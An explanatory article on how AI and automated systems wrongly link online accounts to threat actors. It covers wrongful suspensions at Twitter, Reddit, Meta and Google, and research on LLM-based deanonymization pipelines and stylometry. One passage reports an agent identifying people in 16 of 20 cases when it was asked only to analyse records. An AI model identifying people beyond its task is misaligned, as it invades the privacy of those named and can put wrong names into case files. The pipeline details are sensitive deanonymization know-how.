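# Misattribution when AI systems link online accounts to threat actors

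## What it means to link an account to a threat actor

Attribution, in computer security and in the study of online propaganda, is a judgment about who is behind an account or a hostile act. Social media platforms, AI companies, security firms and police make such judgments to close accounts, warn victims and bring charges. They usually start from a persona, an online identity such as a handle, whose operator may be unknown. They try to link it to a threat actor, a person or group that they believe carries out hostile acts online, such as intrusion, fraud, covert propaganda or abuse. AI systems now do part of this work and have made it much cheaper. A misattribution is an attribution to the wrong account, group or person, and some people have lost their accounts, income or liberty because of one.

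In an invented case, a seller with the handle kestrel_9 offers stolen customer data on a crime forum. To identify the seller, an investigator gives everything kestrel_9 has posted to an AI tool, which compares it with the one million accounts on a site where developers share code. The tool returns the account of Dana, a security tester whom companies pay to break into their systems before criminals do. Dana and kestrel_9 write about the same weaknesses in the same software, which one would expect if they were the same person, but also if they were a security tester and a data thief who had never met.

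The tool outputs a match, which is a statement that two accounts, or an account and a person, belong together. It can also return no match, which researchers call abstention.

### Five claims under one word

If the investigator now writes that kestrel_9 "has been attributed", the reader cannot tell which of at least five claims this is:

1. Two accounts share an operator. Whoever posts as kestrel_9 also uses Dana's account.
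2. An account belongs to a cluster of activity. The sales by kestrel_9 fit a set of break-ins that resemble one another.
3. The cluster is a named group. A gang that security firms already track carried out those break-ins.
4. A named person runs the account. Dana typed the posts.
5. A state or company directs the group. Somebody gave the gang its orders.

Each claim needs evidence that the one before it does not supply. The first can rest on a resemblance or a shared trace, and it doesn't identify anyone by name. The cyber-policy scholar Herbert Lin gives typing rhythm as an example in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016). The timing of a person's keystrokes may be unique, but without a database that links it to a name, an investigator can say only that the same person carried out two intrusions. In the kestrel_9 case, the developer account already carries Dana's name, which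 makes it easy to go from the first claim straight to the fourth.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has published minimum standards for the second and third claims. Wilhoit and Falcone presented them in *From clusters to actors* at a conference in September 2025. An activity cluster normally requires at least two related events, such as a phishing email at one bank and an infection at another that involve the same malicious file. Analysts must record why they think the link is more than coincidence, but they don't need to know who is responsible. They normally watch a cluster for at least six months before treating it as the work of a single actor, to avoid grouping unrelated opportunists together. Naming a group requires high confidence, several reliable sources, and evidence about the attacker, the attacker's infrastructure, the tools and the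 victims.

A threat group's name is a label for activity. Secureworks' *Counter Threat Unit Researchers Publish Threat Group Definitions* defines a threat group as a cluster of observed activity, and a threat actor as a real person or organisation with a real location. Under these definitions, the two need not correspond one to one. For example, a subcontractor may take on a new client, groups may share servers, and one intelligence service may run several teams that look nothing alike from outside.

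The step to a named person is harder, and Lin tells a story to show why. George, working from a computer in Greece, takes over Karen's computer in Arkansas and uses it to attack a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. An investigator who traces the traffic back one step finds Karen, who is innocent. One who traces it to Greece finds a machine associated with George, but this doesn't prove he was at the keyboard, because someone might have stolen his login. Lin compares this to a fatal road accident, where knowing whose car hit the pedestrian does not settle who was driving. Evidence from outside the machines strengthens the case against George. Eight days before the attack, he had asked in a private forum about security at that facility.

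George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group whose head is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer. Lin argues that one could make a plausible case that China, Greece, Russia or the gang directed him, and that choosing among them takes legal and political judgment as well as facts.

The order of the five claims is only a rule of thumb. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant reported on a group it called APT1. It had high confidence that the group was part of Unit 61398 of the Chinese army but, as Lin recounts, was far less sure of the real names behind the personas it had profiled. Its evidence was about the whole organisation: which industries the group stole from, the Shanghai networks it worked from, and the unit's recruiting and communication lines. Mandiant also conceded that another secret organisation with the same mission might have been working right outside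 the unit's gates. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) puts the named person last. Its four degrees are "actors based in a country", an organisation, an organisation acting for a state, and named individuals working for that organisation on the state's behalf.

Real reports mix these levels. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's Claude models, covers a Russian-speaking operator known by a handle, clusters of "suspected" affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters, and two operators whom the company identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. It calls one attribution "consistent with" public reporting about the group Midnight Blizzard, which MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, ties to Russia's foreign intelligence service. These findings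 reflect very different amounts of knowledge, and people who repeat them can easily drop hedges such as "suspected" and "consistent with".

### Who makes the links, and where AI enters

The people who link accounts to threat actors see different evidence. A platform or an AI company holds login records and private content that no outsider can check. A security firm sees its customers' networks. Secureworks, which monitored more than 4,000 of these networks when it published its definitions, acknowledged that its view was neither perfect nor free of bias. Police can compel an internet provider to name a subscriber. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups work largely from public material, and Smith and colleagues note that platforms cut back outsiders' access to data in 2024 and 2025. Online crowds have only public posts and a search engine, and usually nobody in them is held accountable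 for a mistake. Even professionals have few common rules. According to Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023), public standards for attributing influence campaigns "remain inconsistent".

Anthropic publishes an outline of its own procedure. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page the work has six steps:

- Detect: detection tools, the enforcement team, outside partners and public sources turn up concerning activity.
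- Investigate: investigators review what the actor was doing and by what methods.
- Attribute: "where the evidence allows", they work out who is behind it.
- Disrupt: the company bans the accounts involved.
- Strengthen: the findings go into better classifiers (automatic filters that flag misuse), policies and product safeguards.
- Share: when relevant, the company passes what it has learned to governments, other threat intelligence teams and the public.

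The company attributes accounts only in some cases, so it can ban one without knowing who owns it. A wrongful ban can therefore result from misreading what the user was doing, even if nobody is wrongly named. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had found through automated safeguards and human investigation and banned for malicious cyber activity. They acknowledge that attackers and defenders do some of the same higher-risk work, and Anthropic runs a verification programme so that defenders can continue it. Dana's ordinary work would look much like an attack. The last two steps also matter for Dana, because they can spread a mistake from the original case to filters that screen other users and to other organisations' files.

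AI is used in this sequence to flag activity and, increasingly, to match accounts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents anonymised profiles and had them search the web for the person behind each one. The agents did in minutes what could take a dedicated investigator hours, for one to four dollars a profile. The researchers argue that the models make this work cheaper, not that they notice things a skilled human would miss. At that price, an investigator can check every handle on a forum against every account on a site, instead of spending a day on each comparison and looking only at people already under suspicion. The search can then reach people like Dana, whom nobody suspected of anything before the tool returned the match.

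Investigators used to read a highly skilled operation as a sign of a well-funded state. Anthropic now reports that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation, because a lone activist, ordinary criminals and a state spy each used AI to run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

### The kinds of misattribution

The plainest error is the wrong person: Dana is not kestrel_9, and the two merely share a trade and its vocabulary.

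An analyst can also be right about what an intruder did but wrong about which group did it. The editors of MITRE ATT&CK caution that different organisations' definitions of groups overlap only partly, and that organisations may disagree about specific activity. Analysts identify attackers partly by their habits, known as TTPs (tactics, techniques and procedures), but *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) describes how a habit that seems exclusive to one group may turn up in another as more reports come in. Some attackers plant false flags, and Unit 42's analysts are supposed to ask whether the attacker chose the victims to implicate another actor.

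A third error is to mistake a real user for a fake one, so that the platform concludes the person does not exist rather than naming the wrong person. Platforms that hunt for covert propaganda look for accounts pushing the same message. According to Smith and colleagues, one difficulty in the field is distinguishing the originator of a campaign from others who spread similar or identical content. A sincere person who reposts a slogan can therefore look like part of the campaign.

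When an account is hijacked, the link between account and owner is correct, but someone else carried out the activity. Anthropic's report has several examples involving API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use an AI model and bill the customer for it. Thieves who take a key get free computing and something to resell, and their activity appears to be the owner's. One activist campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys and mixed its traffic with the owners' traffic.

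Criminals who steal an identity act under the victim's name or papers. Anthropic describes fraudsters who sent people to a lookalike verification page and relayed the real identity check through it. The victims completed a genuine check, while the fraudsters captured their documents and the verified session. A passport on file is therefore weaker evidence of who is using an account than it seems. A better matching tool might have spared Dana, but it would not help the owner of a hijacked account, because the tool would correctly match the account to its owner, and the mistake would be blaming the owner for what the hijacker did.

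### How to count a matching tool's errors

The correct answer about kestrel_9 depends on whether the seller has an account on the developer site, and the investigator does not know whether they do.

| | Tool returns the right account | Tool returns a wrong account | Tool abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller has an account on the site | Correct match | Wrong match | Missed link |
| The seller has no account on the site | Cannot happen | Wrong match | Correct abstention |

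An experiment by Lermen and colleagues provides numbers for the top row. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had publicly linked their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed identifying details and had an AI agent try to work out who the users were. It got 226 right and 25 wrong, and abstained on nearly all the rest. Recall is the share of true links that the tool finds, here 226 out of 338, or 67%. Precision is the share of returned matches that are correct, here 226 out of 251, or 90%. The false match rate is how often the tool returns a wrong match when a true one exists, here 25 out of 338, or about 7%.

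The measure for the bottom row is the false positive identification rate, which is how often the tool returns a match when no true match exists. The Hacker News experiment cannot measure this rate because all 338 users had a profile to find. If the seller never signed up on the developer site, this is the only error rate that applies to Dana.

The bottom row matters more when the base rate is low. The base rate is how common true links are among the cases examined, before anyone weighs the evidence. Here it is the share of forum sellers who also have an account on the developer site. If hardly any do, most of the tool's matches may come from the bottom row, and those are all wrong. Precision falls as the base rate falls, even though recall and the two error rates stay the same. If a vendor measured precision in a test where everyone had a true match, that figure is a poor guide to the tool's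 precision on the forum.

Most such tools attach a score to each match, and the user sets a cut-off below which the tool abstains. A higher cut-off usually means fewer wrong matches and more missed links. The score can be read as a percentage only if the tool is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. For example, if a well-calibrated tool is "90% sure" of a hundred matches, about ninety of them are correct. (Lermen and colleagues use "calibrate" to mean choosing the cut-off.) A score can be a poor guide to how likely a match is to be correct. In one of their tests on Reddit users, Lermen and colleagues used the measured similarity of two profiles as the confidence score, and even pairs with high scores were not reliably the same person.

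## Cases in which people were wrongly linked or suspended

Lermen and colleagues could count their agent's mistakes because they already knew the correct answer for all 338 people. A platform that suspends an account has no such answers to check against. Most of what outsiders know about real misattributions comes from cases that someone, often the person affected, noticed and publicised.

The companies in these cases seem to have relied on a location, a hashtag, a reused username or a burst of activity, which are cruder signals than an AI agent's reading of two profiles. They seldom disclosed which signal they used, or whether a person looked at the result before they acted on it. None of them has said that a large language model made the mistake.

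### Americans on a list of Russian trolls

In autumn 2017 Twitter searched for accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online to divide voters. Twitter suspended about 2,750 accounts and gave the handles to Congress, and the House Intelligence Committee published them.

One handle on the list was @RobbyDelaware. Motherboard (2017), the technology section of the news outlet VICE, traced it to Robert Delaware, a Californian who had moved to the country of Georgia in 2010 and worked there as a commercial actor and English teacher. He mostly tweeted about books, films and television. After Twitter suspended him on 17 October, he opened a support case and wrote to every company address he could find, including the ones for advertisers and job applicants, but nobody answered. Twitter told Motherboard that it was "confident in the methodology"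 but would not say why he was on the list.

Delaware thought he had been misidentified because he lived in a country bordering Russia and had used the hashtag #ColumbianChemicals on 11 September 2014. The agency's trolls were using the hashtag to spread a false story about an explosion at a Louisiana chemical plant, and Delaware used it to report the hoax. According to Global Voices (2018), an international news site that looked into his case, he alerted Twitter's security team that day and posted a list of around 100 accounts involved. A rule that selected accounts by this hashtag would flag both the trolls and Delaware. He had also posted seven tweets in Russian, all satirical or politically neutral.

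Nobody has confirmed that these were the signals. If they were, there was some reason to flag him, since each is probably more common among the agency's trolls than among other users. But they are weak evidence against any one person, and Global Voices argued that even a quick human review would have shown why he used the hashtag.

Twitter restored the account by 6 November, twenty days after suspending it and a few days after Motherboard's story. Twitter told Delaware by email that the account had been mistakenly labelled as spam, according to VICE's *Twitter Re-Activated an Account*. That explanation is strange because Twitter had reported the account to Congress as part of a Russian operation. Twitter declined to say whether it would ask Congress to amend the list.

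Delaware wrongly guessed that he was the only real person on the list. Linvill and Warren (2018), in *Troll Factories*, report working with journalists to find and speak to four people on the list who had nothing to do with the agency. The committee left these four "and others" off the updated list of 3,841 handles that it released in June 2018, about seven months later.

The updated list also had mistakes. Linvill and Warren of Clemson University collected the tweets from these handles and found 24 accounts that were not doing the agency's work. Six were selling things such as diet products, payday loans and essay-writing services, and 18 seemed to be ordinary people.

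This is the closest any of these cases comes to a measured error rate, and it is rough. The 24 accounts were 0.6% of the 3,841 handles. However, 1,034 of the handles had not tweeted in the period studied, and the researchers set aside another 1,472 that mostly tweeted in other languages. If the 24 all tweeted in English, they made up nearly 2% of the English-language accounts that could be checked. The count could also be too high, because the agency's staff were paid to pose as ordinary people and some of their accounts might have been mistaken for real ones. The 24 were also unusually active. They had posted 154,832 tweets, about one in thirteen of those that would otherwise have gone into the analysis, so a few wrong accounts could have distorted a study of the whole campaign.

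### How one platform's list became another's

Reddit published a list of 944 suspected troll accounts in April 2018. Three of them belonged to a user called ajcrwl, who gave their location as the Russian city of Omsk and posted about a video game and growing roses. "I just happen to be from Russia," they wrote in a public complaint on 12 April.

Global Voices tried to work out what had gone wrong. The user sometimes connected through a VPN, a service that hides a person's internet address behind another one, and had closed one Reddit account in January and immediately opened another. Global Voices checked the user's VPN addresses against its records of the agency's infrastructure, which it described as robust but not exhaustive, and found no matches. Its best guess was that the VPN and the three accounts together had triggered an automatic rule. By 17 April Reddit had unbanned all three accounts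 and removed them from its list, along with a fourth belonging to Robert Delaware, whom it had also banned.

Global Voices had also noticed that 106 of the usernames on Reddit's list were in use on Twitter. On 9 May it found that Twitter had restricted nearly all of those accounts for "unusual activity". They included the accounts of ajcrwl, Delaware (restricted for the second time) and an apparently real marketer in Brazil. Another, @LGBTUnited, had no apparent connection to the troll-farm page of the same name. Twitter did not restrict some accounts that did look fake or spammy.

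Global Voices concluded that Twitter was working from the first version of Reddit's list, with little or no checking. If so, Twitter had missed a correction that Reddit made three weeks earlier. Twitter had also apparently treated a shared username as proof that the same operator ran both accounts, although anyone can register a name that somebody else uses on another site.

### A real network, credited to the wrong country

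In February 2019 Twitter removed 228 accounts from its public data on the Internet Research Agency after deciding that a different network, in Venezuela, had run them. Twitter was right that the accounts were run as a network, but it had attributed them to the wrong group.

Company officials told Bloomberg (*Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity*, 2019) that the accounts resembled the agency's in several ways. For example, their operators had signed up using the same relatively obscure internet phone provider. But two unrelated groups that needed phone numbers could easily find the same provider. According to Twitter's *Retrospective Review* (2019), the mistake came to light when an external researcher sent in information after the company released new data on 31 January. Twitter's staff then investigated further and attributed the network to Venezuela with more confidence,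 though they could not tie it to any government.

The false label stood for about a year. Twitter (2018) announced the total of 3,841 Russian accounts in January 2018, and its post now has a footnote about the 228 accounts. In the meantime, others relied on Twitter's attribution. In August 2018 the Senate Intelligence Committee displayed an exhibit showing a surge of Russian tweets in 2017. Bloomberg reported the same month that recycled stories from a single partisan website accounted for as much as 95% of the agency's English-language tweets in October 2017. Linvill and Warren's own paper described a spike in late July and early August of that year, and attributed it to the agency shifting its resources to right-wing personas.

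After the correction, the Clemson researchers said there had been no surge of agency activity in mid-2017 and began revising their data. Warren told Bloomberg that it is relatively easy to see that accounts are coordinated but hard to say who is behind them, "even with all of Twitter's behind-the-scenes data".

### Meta's bans

The people in the next cases lost accounts because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decided they were fraudsters or child abusers. Meta mostly knew, or could have found out, who the owners were, but it was wrong about what they had done.

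*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation from July 2026. Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal, taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta notified her that it had flagged the accounts for deletion for fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not appeal again. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* (2026) adds that Meta never told her which post had broken the rules, so she had nothing specific to dispute.

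Athenia Rodney has run JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child-exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn. None of this worked until the *Times* intervened. If the hackers posted the material, Meta blamed her for what they had done. Such hijackings are not isolated. In May 2026, according to Constantin, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to target 34,000 Instagram accounts.

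Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the new tools catch 10% more violations than the company's human moderators do, with 13% fewer mistakes. He also said that older tools had banned all five of the accounts that the *Times* had raised. Both statements could be true without telling a user much about the chance of a wrongful ban:

- The 13% is relative. If staff get 100 decisions in 1,000 wrong, the new tools get 87 wrong. If staff get 10 wrong, the tools get about 9 wrong. Meta's figure fits either case.
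- A "mistake" may be a wrongful ban or a missed violation. A tool that misses far fewer violations could make fewer mistakes overall and still ban more innocent people.
- The comparison is between new tools and staff. It has no bearing on the older tools that made these five bans.

Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, cites a *Financial Times* report that large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June. Meta aimed for at least 90% automation for some kinds of violation by the end of 2026, and some employees warned that the change was happening too fast and with too little oversight.

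Reports differ on what Meta promised about appeals. Constantin writes that in March the company said it would give AI more power over them, while Notebookcheck points out that Meta's announcement used appeals against suspensions as an example of decisions people would still lead.

Human reviewers do not always catch the error. In a 2025 case that the BBC reported and Slashdot excerpted, a moderator reviewed a man's Instagram ban in June and upheld it. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account, apologised and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Meta banned him again, this time on Facebook too. Meta restored his Facebook account two days later, but he was still locked out of Instagram when the BBC published its story.

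Around the same time, Meta announced that it had removed 600,000 accounts linked to predatory behaviour towards children. The share removed by mistake is unknown, but even a 1% error rate would mean 6,000 wrongful removals. TechRound reports that Charles Fossett-Lee, who runs gymnastics classes in California for children from three months to 15 years old, told ABC7 that Meta had taken down his business's pages and his personal account. Meta's reason is not public, but a children's gym presumably posts a lot about children, and that alone may have triggered a filter. In June 2025 Meta admitted to wrongly removing some Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem with bans.

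AI Incident Database's *Incident 1219* records similar complaints from users who lost Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp accounts after being flagged for child exploitation. The entry says automated systems "allegedly" flagged them. Users who blame AI usually infer this from the speed of the decision and the lack of a response afterward. They may be right, but a human moderator who decided quickly and sent a form letter would look much the same to them.

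### Security systems that shut out the owner

Some suspensions come from systems meant to protect accounts from intruders. No Kings, a US protest coalition, held a national day of action on 17 October 2026 to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Instagram suspended the coalition's account. The page was back after about 90 minutes, but Wallace reports that its administrators could not get in for several more hours.

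Meta first attributed the No Kings Instagram suspension to people posting, sharing or commenting at unusually high rates. The next day its communications chief, Andy Stone, said that security systems had detected a tool based on Anthropic's Claude reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, and that automated protections had wrongly reacted. Instagram's engineers had traced the suspension to this "reading" activity, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026).

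Reading posts faster than a person could used to be a fair sign of a scraper or a hijacker's script. It is a weaker sign now that a campaign's staff can ask an AI assistant to read a few hundred posts for them. The spread of AI can therefore cause misattributions even when the mistake comes from a conventional rate limit.

Outsiders usually have to take such explanations on trust, but a case in Brazil brought slightly more scrutiny. In October 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting his posts and favouring his opponent. Nobody had accused Lula's accounts of belonging to a threat actor, but Meta again blamed technical error. The court gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. Prosecutors then argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined Meta's explanation, and that Meta had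 not fully complied with an order to explain how its AI tool treats content about each of them. Meta denies any unequal treatment, and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine it.

Google admitted a similar mistake in 2026. On 28 November a developer named Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account, and millions of people saw it. He had been trying to pass an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app, so other developers concluded that they could lose their email by using the company's AI tools. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that within two days Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" by automated systems that look for signs of hijacking or abuse, and said it had nothing to do with AI use. Noah had his account back within a day.

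A mistake like this does more harm at Google than at a company that sells one product, because people use a Google account for email, photos and resetting their other passwords. Google says that users who break the rules of Gemini or Antigravity normally lose access only to that service, after a warning. But its anti-hijacking system can disable the whole account, even when it flags someone by mistake. Google promised to let more people unlock their accounts with a code sent by text message.

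### Comparing the cases

| Case | Signal | What made the error | Who exposed it | Time to correction | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware on Twitter, 2017 | Perhaps a hashtag, his location and tweets in Russian | Probably simple automation | A reporter | 20 days | His handle on the published list; new restrictions in 2018 |
| ajcrwl on Reddit, 2018 | Perhaps a VPN and several accounts | Probably simple automation | The user | About a week | A restriction on Twitter |
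| 228 "Russian" accounts, 2018–19 | Shared phone provider, among others | Undisclosed | An outside researcher | About a year | A Senate exhibit and published analyses |
| Rodney on Meta, reported 2026 | Alleged abuse material on hijacked accounts | Meta's older tools | Rodney, then a newspaper | Only after the newspaper stepped in | No public account of how it happened |
| No Kings on Instagram, 2026 | Fast reading by an AI tool | Automated protections | The organisers | 90 minutes, then several hours for full access | Lost reach on the day itself |
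| Noah on Google, 2026 | Supposed signs of hijacking | Automated protections | Noah, in a viral post | Less than a day | The same system, with easier recovery promised |

In every case in the table, someone outside the company reported the error, and the fastest corrections went to people with an audience. Sharma points out that Noah had a viral post and a reply from someone at Google DeepMind, while most people in his position have only the appeal form. Meta told the Brazilian court that people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Rodney tried everything an ordinary user can, without success. Recovering an account was also often easier than undoing the other damage. Delaware recovered his accounts on two platforms, but the list naming him was already public, and Twitter restricted him again.

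These cases do not show how often such errors happen. A wrongly banned person who gives up, or whose case no reporter covers, does not appear in the record. The reported cases also tend to involve people with a sympathetic story and documents to support it. Some of the tens of thousands of people who have signed petitions against Meta's bans may have been banned correctly, since fraudsters appeal too. The cases also do not show whether newer AI makes more or fewer mistakes, because Meta blames its older tools and nobody has identified the systems behind most of the other cases.

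Outsiders found the 24 handles that didn't belong on the Russian list because they could look up each handle and read what it had posted. Meta published no comparable list of the 600,000 accounts it removed, and it could hardly publish one for accounts accused of child abuse without spreading the accusation.

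## How AI systems match accounts to each other and to people

The companies in these cases seem to have acted on one or two crude signals at a time. Newer matching tools combine many weak clues, none of which would identify anyone alone. Some tools link two accounts to one operator, and others link an account to a profile with a real name on it, but the procedure is much the same. The tool compares one profile, the query, with a pool of candidates and returns either the best candidate or no match.

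### The Netflix attack

In 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings by about 480,000 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that anyone who knew a little about a subscriber's viewing could usually find that subscriber's record. Eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks.

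Narayanan and Shmatikov's method scored each record by how well it fitted the known ratings and dates. A match on an obscure film counted for more than a match on a popular one, because fewer people would share it by chance. If the best score was not well above the second best, the method reported no match. To test this rule, they ran a search, deleted the correct record and searched again. The method usually found the record the first time and reported no match the second time. The second search resembles Dana's situation if the seller has no account on the developer site.

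The method needed a table with a film, a score and a date in every row. Forum posts don't come in that form, so anyone who wanted to match forum accounts had to write special software or read the posts themselves.

Language models remove most of that work. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents that searched pools of 1,000 subscribers with only general instructions in plain English. Given eight ratings, the agents did about as well as the 2008 method. Given only two, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right subscriber 79.2% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older method and 53.3% for an agent running Anthropic's Claude 4.5.

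Ko and colleagues examined the gap between the two models. Claude often left several plausible candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 used weaker clues, such as how close the dates were, to choose one. The right record was always in the pool and the score counted only correct answers, so a wrong guess never lowered it. In a real investigation the right person may be missing from the pool, and a model that always picks someone will then name the wrong person.

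### From posts to a match

Lermen and colleagues built a pipeline that does for ordinary posts what the Netflix attack did for ratings. It has four steps.

The first is to extract facts. A language model reads everything an account has posted and writes a short profile of its owner, covering things like job, town, hobbies, opinions and details the person revealed by accident. In one experiment, another model first removed comments that revealed nothing about the owner. For kestrel_9, the profile might record that the seller knows a particular login system well, follows ice hockey and complains about long winters.

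The second step uses embeddings to search for candidates with similar profiles. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a piece of text. The numbers work like map coordinates, but usually in hundreds of dimensions. Texts with similar meanings are close together even if they share no words, so "nurse on a children's ward" would be near "works in paediatrics". A computer can find the nearest points among millions very quickly, and the pipeline keeps the nearest 15 or 100 candidates as a shortlist.

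This step is much better at drawing up a shortlist than at choosing from it. In a test on Reddit users, the right candidate was among the nearest 15 about 80% of the time, but was the nearest only about 60% of the time. Accounts can also be near each other because their users share interests, even if different people run them. *Can We Unmask the Underground?* (Amadou, Fouad and Motii, 2026) uses embeddings of members of three crime forums to find communities, such as people interested in phishing. Dana and kestrel_9 would be neighbours in these embeddings whether or not they are the same person.

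In the third step, a language model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest candidate. In two of the experiments it could also reject them all, and a stronger model then checked the chosen pair. Lermen and colleagues illustrate this step with invented film reviews. The query praises an actor in a rooftop fight, and the model picks a candidate who mentions the same actor, fight and neon lighting over one who gave the film a similar score. Its output gives the reason that the three details are unlikely to coincide by chance. This is sensible, but the neon lighting would be poor evidence if every reviewer mentioned it, and the model estimates how rare the details are without counting anything. The 2008 method counted how many people had rated each film.

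The last step gives each proposed match a confidence score, and the system abstains if the score is below the cut-off. In two experiments, the checking model supplied the score. In the third, a smaller model ran a tournament, comparing the proposed matches in pairs and picking the more plausible of each. The tournament ranks the matches but doesn't estimate how likely each one is to be right. It also needs a large batch of queries, so an investigator with a single handle couldn't use it.

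### What the experiments found

The agent that identified 226 of the 338 Hacker News users instead searched the open web, deciding for itself where to look. It did less well on two smaller groups from Reddit. Of 25 academics, it identified 13 correctly and five incorrectly, a precision of 72%. Of 36 people who had asked for career advice, it identified nine correctly and one incorrectly. It abstained on the rest, probably because many of them had discussed software work in general terms.

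Lermen and colleagues ran one test on people whose identities really were hidden. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had talked about their past research and proposed names for 11. The researchers checked each name by hand and rejected two because the transcripts contradicted the named scientists' academic profiles. They judged the other nine correct but had no answer key to confirm this.

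An agent may also identify someone without being asked. Ko and colleagues built artificial cases in which an agent received anonymised records and a second source that mentioned the same people. When Claude 4.5 was given an ordinary analysis task that did not ask it to identify anyone, it still linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. An investigator who asks an agent to summarise a suspect's posts could therefore also get a name, which could enter the case file before anyone has decided to look for one.

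Lermen and colleagues tested the four-step pipeline on larger groups, where they could vary the cut-off and see how the results changed. In the first test, they started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users, after removing names, links and other direct identifiers. In the second, they split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between the site's main film community and five smaller ones, and tried to match the two parts. In the third, they split Reddit users' histories into earlier and later parts with a one-year gap between them, and tried to match 5,000 earlier parts to a pool of 10,000 later ones.

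| Test | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Netflix-style method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Film communities on Reddit | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit before and after a gap | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

"Recall at 99% precision" means that the researchers set the cut-off so that 99 of every 100 returned matches were correct, and counted how many of the true links the tool still found. In the LinkedIn test, this means the tool linked about 445 people correctly and four or five wrongly. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning step, since searching by embedding alone found only 4.4%. The 45.1% figure is uncertain, because when the researchers studied the effect of pool size, they got 33.0% for the same number of candidates at the same precision.

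The film result is low because the tool had only film reviews to work with, and nearly half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for those users and 48.1% for users who had mentioned ten or more. If kestrel_9 posts only prices and file sizes, it will be much harder to identify than someone who chats for years about work and family. The people in the LinkedIn test had put their names to their accounts, so they were probably easier to find than a careful criminal would be.

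### Larger pools

The developer site in Dana's case has a million accounts. Lermen and colleagues measured how recall at 90% precision changes with the size of the candidate pool, and extrapolated the trend to pools they could not test.

| Hacker News candidates | Search and reasoning | Search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
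| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

Each extra candidate raises the chance of a close lookalike, so the tool needs a higher cut-off to keep precision at 90%, and more true matches fall below it. With the reasoning step, the fitted trend loses about nine percentage points of recall for each tenfold increase in the pool. The last two rows are untested straight-line projections of this trend. A similar projection from the Reddit histories gives about 35% recall at a million candidates, and Lermen and colleagues warn that it has wide margins of error.

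The table describes a tool whose operator resets the cut-off for each pool. If an investigator tunes a tool on 10,000 accounts and then runs it on a million with the same cut-off, precision will probably fall instead, because more accounts that merely resemble the target will score above it. All of these figures also assume that the person being sought is in the pool.

### Writing style

Lermen's pipeline relies mostly on what people write about. Stylometry infers authorship from how people write, and researchers in that field try to control for shared topics. Dana and kestrel_9 know the same software, which the pipeline would count as evidence that they are the same person, while a good stylometric comparison might show that they punctuate quite differently.

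In *Doppelgänger Finder* (2014), Afroz, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested stylometry on four crime forums whose databases had leaked, one in Russian, one in English and two in German. They counted features such as punctuation marks, short runs of letters, common words like "for" and "the", and spellings like "l33t". To check whether two accounts belonged to one person, they trained a classifier on every author except the first and measured how strongly the first author's texts resembled the second's. They repeated this in the other direction and multiplied the two results, so a pair scored highly only if each account's writing resembled the other's. On forum users, this method reached about 85% precision at 82% recall, so roughly one in seven of the pairs it returned was wrong.

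The method needs a lot of text. Accuracy kept improving until the researchers had about 4,500 words per author, and most forum members never write that much. On the Russian forum, only 553 of 38,279 members at the beginner rank had done so. Precision in picking a passage's author from among the forum's members was 77% to 84% on private messages but 44% to 72% on public posts, which are shorter and read more like advertisements. Police or researchers with a leaked database can use the private messages, but an outsider sees only the public posts.

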